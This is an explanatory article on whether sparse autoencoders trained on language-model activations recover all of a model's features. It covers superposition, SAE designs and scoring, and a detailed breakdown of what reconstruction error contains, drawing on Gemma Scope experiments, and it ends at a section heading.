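# Do sparse autoencoders find all of a model's features, and do those features hold on new inputs?

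## What a sparse autoencoder is, and four questions to ask of its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model. It takes in a vector of numbers from partway through the larger network and outputs an approximate copy, built from a few entries in a large learned list of directions called the dictionary. Ideally each entry stands for something a person can name, like the sport of rugby or text in base64 code. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. They can be very large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million entries, trained on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4.

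Researchers disagree about whether such a dictionary is an inventory of what the model represents, partly because "did the SAE find the real features?" combines several questions that can have different answers.

### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of activations with hundreds or thousands of components. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the vector that runs through the whole stack, with each layer adding its output to it.

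One could try to read this vector one neuron at a time. That mostly fails. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that in large language models a neuron seldom matches one clean property of the text; many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. Their alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, on which the model represents each property by a direction, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of directions:

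$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Whether a passage is about rugby is a complicated function of its words, and only the last step, adding the result to the vector, is linear. The best-known evidence for this linearity comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

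A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. A network can tolerate this if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. In one toy experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

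*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the sum above. Linear accessibility adds that a single dot product with some probe vector recovers each $z_i$ to within a small error. If at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active at once, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough when any decoding algorithm is allowed. When the decoder must be linear, about $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and the paper proves a nearly matching lower bound. Both results allow exponentially many features. The difference matters for SAEs because an SAE computes each of its units with one dot product followed by a threshold, and the lower bound still holds when a bias and an activation function are added. So a feature could be represented as a direction in the activations and still be hard for an SAE to read.

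Papers in this field often use "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the SAE learned, which makes it hard to ask whether the two match. Below, a *feature* is a property that the model represents, and a *latent* is one learned unit of an SAE, which may or may not capture a feature.

The linear picture needs two qualifications. First, a model may not represent every feature that would help it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime of the toy model in which some features go unrepresented even though directions already overlap, so a latent may be missing because the model doesn't represent that feature. Second, some features may not fit the sum. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) discusses directions that carry a coordinate or a trigonometric value, where scaling the direction does not mean "more of the same property". For example, models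 appear to place cities on something like a map and integers along a helix.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of latent activations $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

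The vectors $d_i$ are the decoder directions, which make up the dictionary. The SAE's width $M$ is the number of these directions, usually many times the dimension of $x$. Latent $i$ consists of the encoder weights that determine when it is active and the direction $d_i$ it adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most latent activations to zero.

Training minimises a loss of the form

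$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and $S$ is a penalty for using many latents. Raising $\lambda$ buys sparsity at the cost of a worse copy. Nothing in this expression refers to meaning, or to the model's own features. If latents turn out to match features, that is because matching them happens to be a cheap way to reconstruct activations sparsely.

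Researchers enforce sparsity in different ways. Early SAEs for language models use a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and take $S$ to be the sum of the latent activations (their L1 norm). This penalty provides a usable gradient for training, but it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly latents are active. The penalty also requires a constraint on the length of each $d_i$, because otherwise halving every activation and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the output.

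Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active latents in advance. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch during training, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives every latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, which removes weak false activations without shrinking real ones. Here $S$ is the number of active latents. This count has no useful gradient, since it stays constant until a value crosses the threshold and then jumps. The method instead estimates how the *average* loss would change, using inputs whose values fall close to the threshold. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations of the model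 Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK, and human raters found latents from both about equally interpretable. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic design.

### What the usual scores measure

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means one no better than guessing the average.

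Loss recovered looks instead at what the model does with the copy. Researchers run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation and measure its cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

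$CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. If a model's loss is 3 normally, 10 with the activation zeroed and 3.35 with the reconstruction in its place, the SAE has recovered 95%. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), an SAE with 768 latents on GPT-2 Small recovered 91.5% and one with 98,304 latents recovered 98.0%. Zeroing an activation does so much damage that even poor reconstructions score well, so some papers report the raw rise in loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rise of 0.08 to 0.24 nats (the natural-log unit of cross-entropy) for ordinary SAEs on nine models, whose own losses run from about 2.5 to 4.5.

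None of these numbers depends on which latents were active, and a useless dictionary can easily score very well on them. Principal component analysis, which rotates the activations onto new perpendicular axes, reconstructs them perfectly, but it is easy to rule out because it isn't sparse. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs that includes it as a baseline, its L0 is roughly equal to the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide SAE that uses exactly one latent per token. With a latent for every possible activation, it would be perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible, but it would have no structure to interpret.

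The scores can also mislead for real SAEs, which are far from either extreme. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one after another, explained the most variance but captured the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, captured the features best despite poor reconstruction.

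### Four questions

So good reconstruction leaves a good deal open. In particular:

1. Is the dictionary complete? It is if it has a latent for every feature that the model represents at that place in the network.
2. Is it sufficient for a behaviour? It is if the model still shows that behaviour when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
3. Is it the dictionary that training always finds? A latent is stable if it reappears when training starts again from a different random seed.
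4. Does it hold on new inputs? Latents might keep their meaning and their use on text unlike the text they were trained on, or lose either.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Whether a dictionary is sufficient also depends on the behaviour in question. It might preserve everything a model does with grammar but lack half of the model's chemistry features.

A dictionary can be stable across training runs without being complete. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, imagines a model with three features and an SAE with three latents. Two of the features are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. If the sparsity penalty is high enough, the loss is lowest when the SAE uses one latent for each common feature alone and one for the pair, which leaves none for the rare feature. Ten training runs that all find this optimum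 will produce dictionaries that agree with one another and miss the same feature.

The word "converged" can cause a similar confusion. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens and confirmed from the training curves that all had converged. That is the right check for comparing reconstruction quality, but it only shows that the loss has leveled off. The dictionary can still depend on the seed, the width, or the amount of training data.

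Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the dependence on data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design that had 500 million. To compare two dictionaries they paired off latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) exceeded 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B the figures were:

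| Training tokens | Both pairings agree on a partner | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Loss recovered was only modestly below the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million. The reassuring results in the middle column come from a weak test, because a latent's best available partner can still be a poor match. For example, one moderately aligned pair from a ReLU SAE matched a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

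Some of the shortfall from 100% would presumably remain with equal data, since SAEs that differ only in their seed also disagree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data brings two runs to the same dictionary if training approaches the true minimum of the loss and every minimum contains the same directions, up to reordering. A flat loss curve is weak evidence that training is near the true minimum, and no evidence that every minimum contains the same directions.

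### Canonical units, and three colours with three shapes

An ideal dictionary would be what Leask and colleagues call a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means the set has no rival versions, complete means it includes all the necessary features, and atomic means no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They doubt that SAEs of any width produce such a set, and they are unsure whether one exists.

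They illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), where every input has one colour and one shape. The natural dictionary has six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A wider SAE could instead have nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate just one.

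Suppose the six feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and every present feature has strength 1. A blue square is then the vector $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$. The blue-square latent has the direction $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ and needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild the input. An encoder can produce this activation for blue squares alone. The dot product of the input with the latent's direction is about 1.41 for a blue square, 0.71 for an input that is blue or square but not both, and 0 for anything else, so with a JumpReLU threshold of 1 the latent is active only on blue squares.

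| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for the count of active latents | $2\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| L1 penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| Has a latent for "blue" | yes | no |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them, but sparsity favours the dictionary of nine. With $k = 1$, a TopK encoder can't reconstruct every input perfectly using the dictionary of six. With $k = 2$, both dictionaries reach zero error and have the same loss.

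By the definitions above, the nine-latent dictionary is sufficient for anything the model does with these inputs, because it changes nothing. It is also incomplete, because it has no latent for any of the six features. A researcher who only looked at examples would find nine clear, nameable latents and no sign that the six features were missing. The two dictionaries would also behave differently on a colour-shape pair that was missing from training.

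The inputs in this example are very regular, which matters for how far it generalises. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until they need to mention a tree standing alone and have to say something like "sidewalktree, no sidewalk". Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of features, and every combination of features occurs with enough variety in strength, then no other dictionary describes all the activations exactly with fewer active latents. The coloured shapes don't meet the condition on combinations and strengths, because nothing is ever red and blue at once and the strengths never vary. Real text is surely richer than nine coloured shapes, but much of the disagreement between the two camps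 is about whether it is rich enough, and whether the result also applies to an SAE that only approximates the activations.

### Why interpretable latents are not enough

If someone searches a dictionary for a latent about some topic and finds none, they can conclude that the model does not represent the topic only if the dictionary is complete. Leask and colleagues give a small example of how this inference can fail. Their SAE with 1,536 latents on GPT-2 Small has a latent for the phrase "make sure". Their SAE with 768 latents, on the same layer, has nothing similar; the nearest directions have a cosine similarity of around 0.3. Someone with only the smaller dictionary might have concluded that the model had no such feature. The missing latent did affect the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, which was 3.29 on inputs where the "make sure" latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger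 SAE's error rose by half as much on those inputs.

A monitor that raises an alarm when a certain latent becomes active has even stricter requirements. The dangerous property must have a latent, and that latent must become active in situations the monitor's builders never saw. A convincing description of the latent guarantees neither. Gao and colleagues cite a case from earlier work on automated explanations, in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" earned a high interpretability score. Someone who built an alarm on that explanation would expect it to go off at every "stop", but it would miss most of them.

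## What the reconstruction error contains

A feature with no latent in the dictionary should leave something in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, each time it is active, as with "make sure" in the smaller GPT-2 SAE. The error is therefore an obvious place to look for what the dictionary lacks, but it also has other sources. The encoder can give a latent the wrong strength, and an activation can contain things that no short sum of directions describes well.

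Researchers often call the reconstruction error "dark matter". The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this term sometimes refers to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and sometimes to the share of influence that runs through error terms in a circuit diagram. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the error vector itself, and most of what follows builds on their measurements.

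### Predicting the size of the error

They used 329 ready-made SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, for the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large text corpus. Early tokens are easier to reconstruct, so they dropped the first 200 of every passage. That left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 for fitting and the rest for scoring.

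Their first experiment looks for a single vector $a$ whose dot product with the activation gives the squared length of the error:

$$a \cdot x \approx \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. Engels and colleagues report values between 70% and 95% for every combination of model, layer, width and L0, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and fall steeply in the last few. The simpler predictors they tried (token identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's own loss) did much worse than the full activation at most layers. Only token identity ever beat it, in the first few layers.

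Missing features would explain this. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features of length 1, and feature $i$ is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. Set $a = \sum_i s_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a \cdot x$ gives exactly the same sum. The fit gets worse when strengths vary. If they follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.90. (The paper prints 0.73, but its own formula gives 0.90.)

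A high score doesn't prove that features are missing. If every active latent added a small error in a random direction, the squared length of the total error would grow with each active latent, and a linear probe could pick that up too. So the experiment shows that the error depends on what is in the activation, but it doesn't show how.

### Predicting the error itself

The next experiment is more demanding. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$, plus a constant, that predicts the whole error vector:

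$$Bx \approx x - \hat{x}$$

Here $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, with lower values for wider SAEs and for SAEs with a higher L0.

A missing feature can leave an error that a linear map predicts from the activation. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular features, $x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2$, and the SAE has a perfect latent for the first and none for the second. The error is $z_2 a_2$, which is the projection of $x$ onto $a_2$, so a linear map predicts all of it. If the SAE instead has both latents, but its threshold zeroes out feature 2 whenever $z_2$ is below 1, the error is $z_2 a_2$ for weak values and zero for strong ones. No linear map predicts this error exactly, because a map that is right for the weak values also predicts a large error for the strong ones.

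Shrinkage could also make the error linear, but it doesn't appear to be the only reason. An SAE that returned 90% of every activation $x$ would leave an error of $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable even though no feature is missing. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage were the only reason, however, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity near 1 with $x$, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

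They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. This split doesn't exactly separate missing features from everything else, because of superposition. With more features than dimensions, the directions of missing features overlap with those of learned ones, so a linear map can't isolate them cleanly, and some of what they contribute ends up in the nonlinear error.

In a simulation, Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE's reconstruction by leaving some directions out of the sum. They added no noise, so missing features were the only source of error. The linear map did not recover all of these features. If it had, the reconstruction plus the predicted error would have explained the same amount of variance however many directions they left out, but it explained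 the least when they left out a middling number.

The method did better on more realistic data. The researchers used an SAE's own reconstructions as stand-in activations, so they knew every direction, then deleted latents and added noise in two places. They used the resulting errors to estimate how much noise the activations contained and how much the SAE had introduced. These estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. This is somewhat reassuring, but the simulation used only directions that an SAE had already learned, and the features it failed to learn may overlap in ways that make the estimates less accurate.

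### A fitted curve and its floor

Gemma Scope has SAEs of seven widths, from 16 thousand latents to one million, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues took those with an L0 nearest 60 and fitted their FVU as a function of width $W$:

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

They also computed the variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction $Bx$ to the reconstruction. It hardly changed with width, so they fitted a horizontal line at 0.122. The two fits together divide the error into three parts:

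| Width | Total FVU | Linear, shrinks with width | Linear, remains | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| Unlimited | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part of the error to features that the dictionary doesn't yet have, because only that part shrinks as latents are added. Based on the fitted exponent, halving it takes about nine times as many latents. If they are right, most of a million-latent SAE's error would remain no matter how many latents were added.

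The last row is a fairly uncertain extrapolation, because it comes from a curve with three free parameters fitted to seven widths. The nonlinear error stayed flat as width increased in the middle layers (layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model). At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, it fell somewhat with width, though this trend is also uncertain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs there. The nonlinear error also falls when L0 rises, so 0.122 applies only to SAEs with about 60 active latents at one layer of one model. An earlier scaling fit for SAEs on GPT-4 also levelled off at a constant, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the origin of such constants as unresolved.

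Larger SAEs also mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicts a larger SAE's squared error well, though less well the more their widths differ. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed roughly constant.

### Are linear and nonlinear error really different?

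If the linear error contains many missing features and the nonlinear error contains few, a new SAE should learn more from the linear error. Engels and colleagues tested this on the errors of an SAE with 16 thousand latents at layer 20. They trained one new SAE on the linear part and one on the nonlinear part, which they describe as about equal in size, for about 100 million tokens each. The SAE trained on the linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error reached about 0.59.

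They then measured how interpretable the new latents were. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples that activated it strongly, then predicted from the explanation alone whether the latent would be active on other text. Across 1,000 random latents from each SAE, the predictions were about 5 percentage points better for latents from the linear error than for those from the nonlinear error. The length of the linear error was also easier to predict from the activation in nearly all 329 SAEs.

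These results agree, but a gap of five points is small. The new SAE accounted for 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error (an FVU of 0.59), with latents almost as easy to explain as the others. That would be surprising if the nonlinear error contained no missing features. It seems more likely that both parts contain some, and that the linear error contains more.

Whatever the nonlinear error consists of, the model's predictions apparently depend on it, so it isn't just unused noise. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much this reduced the extra next-token loss caused by the SAE. Each part reduced it roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps had a slightly larger effect than its size would predict.

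The paper's model of where errors come from is a useful guide to the possible causes. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder $D(x)$ that no few directions can capture, and the SAE has learned the first $m$ of the $n$ features, with slightly wrong directions $d_i$ and strengths $f_i$. Then

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} z_i a_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} (z_i a_i - f_i d_i)}_{\text{errors on learned features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense remainder}}$$

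Only the first sum means that the dictionary is incomplete. A complete dictionary can still have a large error from the other two terms.

### Features with no latent

Changing how many features an SAE has to cover is a better test than comparing errors across existing SAEs. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 195,000 examples or 50 million tokens, at layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models. If an SAE with a fixed number of latents uses most of them for common patterns in general text, restricting the text to medicine should free latents for medical features and reduce the linear error.

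The SAEs trained on medical text explained about 15 to 20 percentage points more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. When O'Neill and colleagues repeated the linear predictions from *Decomposing The Dark Matter*, their SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This is about the best evidence that linear error contains features the SAE has no latents for. It isn't decisive, because training on medical text also fits the SAE's thresholds and strengths to that text, which might reduce linear error without adding any features. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features that a narrow domain requires, but a low linear error supports only a much weaker claim.

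The size of the reconstruction error is a poor measure of how many features are missing. A feature that is active on one token in a million, and supplies a tenth of the activation's squared length when active, accounts for about one ten-millionth of the variance. An error of one percent of the variance could therefore contain 100,000 such features. Even a very small FVU does not show that a dictionary covers a particular rare and dangerous topic.

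### Errors from a weak encoder

Because the encoder reads each latent with a single dot product, an SAE may have the right directions and still combine them badly.

An SAE can leave an error even when its dictionary contains every feature. Suppose three features have directions $a_1, a_2, a_3$ in a plane, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart, so that $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$. At most two are active at once, always with positive strength. Every point in the plane lies between two of the directions, so a solver that works on each activation separately can always recover the strengths. An SAE instead reads feature 1's strength, $z_1$, from the activation $x$ with a single vector $e$. Whenever feature 1 is active, $e \cdot x$ must rise one for one with $z_1$ and not depend on the other features' strengths, which requires $e \cdot a_1 = 1$, $e \cdot a_2 = 0$ and $e \cdot a_3 = 0$. These products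 sum to 1, but they must sum to zero because the directions do. Adding a bias doesn't help. Any SAE that uses at most two latents here therefore leaves an error.

O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove the general case. They consider $N$ features, of which at most $K \ge 2$ are active at once, represented in $M < N$ dimensions with $M \ge K \log(N/K)$. Under a standard condition on the directions, a solver can recover the features' strengths, but an encoder made of one linear step and a nonlinearity cannot always do so. The difference between the encoder's best code and the best possible code is called the amortisation gap. "Amortised" refers to the SAE learning its encoder once, in training, whereas a solver repeats its computation for each input. In simulations with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active,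 O'Neill and Klindt trained encoders on the true strengths. Networks with a hidden layer consistently matched those strengths better than the SAE encoder did, and wider hidden layers helped more. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise says that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and well enough trained.

Reconstruction error can hide a feature from anyone reading the latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example of three features with true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third overlap heavily with other features, and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third doesn't appear at all.

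How much of the error in real SAEs comes from this? Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that searches for a good combination of dictionary directions separately for each activation. They let it use only as many directions as the SAE had used. For layer 20 the fitted curve became

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.136 + 2.342\,W^{-0.272}$$

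with a nonlinear floor of 0.117. At one million latents the total falls from 0.219 to 0.190, so the better encoder does help. The nonlinear floor barely moves, from 0.122 to 0.117, which suggests that weak encoding causes little of the nonlinear error.

More surprisingly, pursuit lowers the estimate of the linear error that would remain at unlimited width from 0.064 of the variance to 0.019. Either the encoder caused most of that error, or extrapolating from seven widths is too imprecise to distinguish the two estimates. In both cases, it would be unwise to treat 0.064 as a measurement of anything in the model.

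Pursuit probably underestimates how much of the error comes from the encoder. It is a greedy search, so it can miss the best combination of directions. The dictionaries were also trained with a weak encoder, which may have favoured directions that are easy to detect over those that match the model's features, and replacing the encoder after training can't correct this.

### Dense signals

SAEs are designed for features that are absent most of the time. A signal that is present on nearly every token needs active latents on nearly every token. Latent activations can't be negative, so a direction whose value can be positive or negative needs two latents with opposite decoder directions. A dense signal spread over 30 dimensions would keep about 30 latents active on each token, which is half the total for an SAE with an L0 of 60. Training may therefore reach a lower loss by leaving much of the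 signal in the error.

Language models do appear to contain such signals. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which some researchers had suspected were training artefacts. When they deleted the subspace that these latents span from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result held at both SAE widths they tried, 16,384 and 32,768, so the density comes from the activations. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens also had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, as expected if each pair covers the two directions along a single line.

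Sun and colleagues identified what some of these latents do. Some follow the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or passage, and others raise the odds of every next token that begins with a certain letter. One group lies largely in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token comes next. When they deleted the direction of one latent in this group, it changed how spread out the model's predictions were. The effect shrank when they froze the scale factor in the model's final normalisation, so the model seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence.

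One group of latents seems to mean different things in different passages. In one text, a pair of opposite latents separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer; in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these directions and asked a language model to judge which of the two topics the continuation resembled. The judge called the result unclear in 2 to 5% of cases with examples from the same passage, and in 53 to 80% with examples from other passages. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents have a general meaning that is hard to name. If their meaning does depend on the passage, though, no fixed label would be right for them.

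The researchers explain less than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. These latents are also signals that SAEs did learn, so the study makes it more plausible that the reconstruction error contains dense signals too, but doesn't measure them.

### Curved features

A feature may also need more than one dimension. The helix that represents integers is one example, and Engels and colleagues cite earlier evidence of circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. An SAE can represent a circle only with a set of straight directions.

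Suppose a feature takes values all around a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has $N$ evenly spaced directions in that plane, only one of which can be active at a time. The encoder picks the nearest direction, and the error is the part of the activation perpendicular to it. The FVU for this feature is about 0.05 with 8 directions and about 0.0005 with 80. With 8 directions, a linear map from the activation would predict only about 5% of the error's variance, so the error from a circular feature is almost entirely nonlinear.

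But the error also goes to zero as latents are added. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the general point that curvature alone doesn't establish a permanent floor, only that a finer approximation needs more directions. Curvature can still make the error fall very slowly. For a smooth surface of dimension $d$, the squared error from picking the nearest of $N$ directions falls roughly as $N^{-2/d}$. Ten times as many latents cut the error by a factor of 100 on a circle, where $d = 1$, but only by about a third when $d = 10$. Over the widths that are practical to train, such a slow decline might be hard to distinguish from a floor, especially if training uses most new latents for something else.

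### Telling the causes apart

All of these causes produce the same kind of object, a leftover vector, but they should respond differently when researchers change the SAE. Reasoning from the arguments above, one would expect:

| Cause of the error | Wider dictionary, same L0 | Better encoder, same dictionary | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with no latent | falls | little change | little change |
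| Weak encoder | may persist | falls | unclear |
| More active features than L0 allows | may fall, if latents combine features | little change | falls |
| Dense signal | persists | little change | falls |
| Curved feature | falls, slowly if it has many dimensions | little change | falls |

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stays flat as width grows, barely changes with a better encoder, and falls as L0 rises. That pattern fits a dense signal or too tight a limit on active latents better than it fits missing features or a weak encoder. Engels and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the SAE makes errors on features it has already learned, and they attribute the error left after pursuit to the dictionary and the sparsity limit. They expect a dense signal to appear mainly in the linear error, because a linear map can recover a signal that has a subspace to itself. Curved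 features of many dimensions are also possible, since the error from them would not visibly shrink over this range of widths.

Engels and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions of the components feeding into layer 20 explained only 4% to 14% of the variance in that layer's nonlinear error. The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction explained 50%, but that number means little because the nonlinear error is defined as $x - \hat{x} - Bx$, which includes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

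More specific experiments could distinguish between the remaining candidate explanations. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a dense side channel, a small set of directions that are always available and don't count towards L0. If this lowered the floor by much more than adding the same number of ordinary latents, a dense signal would be the likely cause. To test for curvature, one could measure the error within the plane of a known circular feature as the dictionary grows. The most convincing evidence for a missing feature would be a specific property that someone can read from a small SAE's error, that has no latent in that SAE, and that gets one in a larger SAE trained on the same activations. The "make sure" latent comes close to meeting these conditions.

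## Whether the latents are sufficient for the model's behaviour

A dictionary with gaps can still be sufficient for some behaviours, such as choosing between "is" and "are". To define sufficiency for a given behaviour exactly, one has to choose a set of inputs $D$, a measure $d$ of how far apart two outputs are, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The SAE is sufficient for that behaviour if

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\big[\, d\big(M(p),\, M_{\hat{x}}(p)\big) \,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

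where $M(p)$ is the model's output on the prompt $p$, and $M_{\hat{x}}(p)$ is its output when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces the activation. The same SAE can pass with one choice of $D$, $d$ or $\varepsilon$ and fail with another. The result also depends on the encoder, not only on the dictionary.

A common choice for $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's original probabilities $P$ for the next token with its new probabilities $Q$:

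$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The cross-entropy loss, by contrast, depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 49%, and after the replacement it gives "cat" 50% and "carburettor" 49%. Wherever the next word is "cat", the loss is unchanged, although the prediction is much worse. Over a large amount of text, "dog" comes next often enough to raise the average loss. If the original model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the average rise in loss equals the average KL divergence. On a short list of prompts, the two can differ a lot.

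### Reconstruction error is a weak guide

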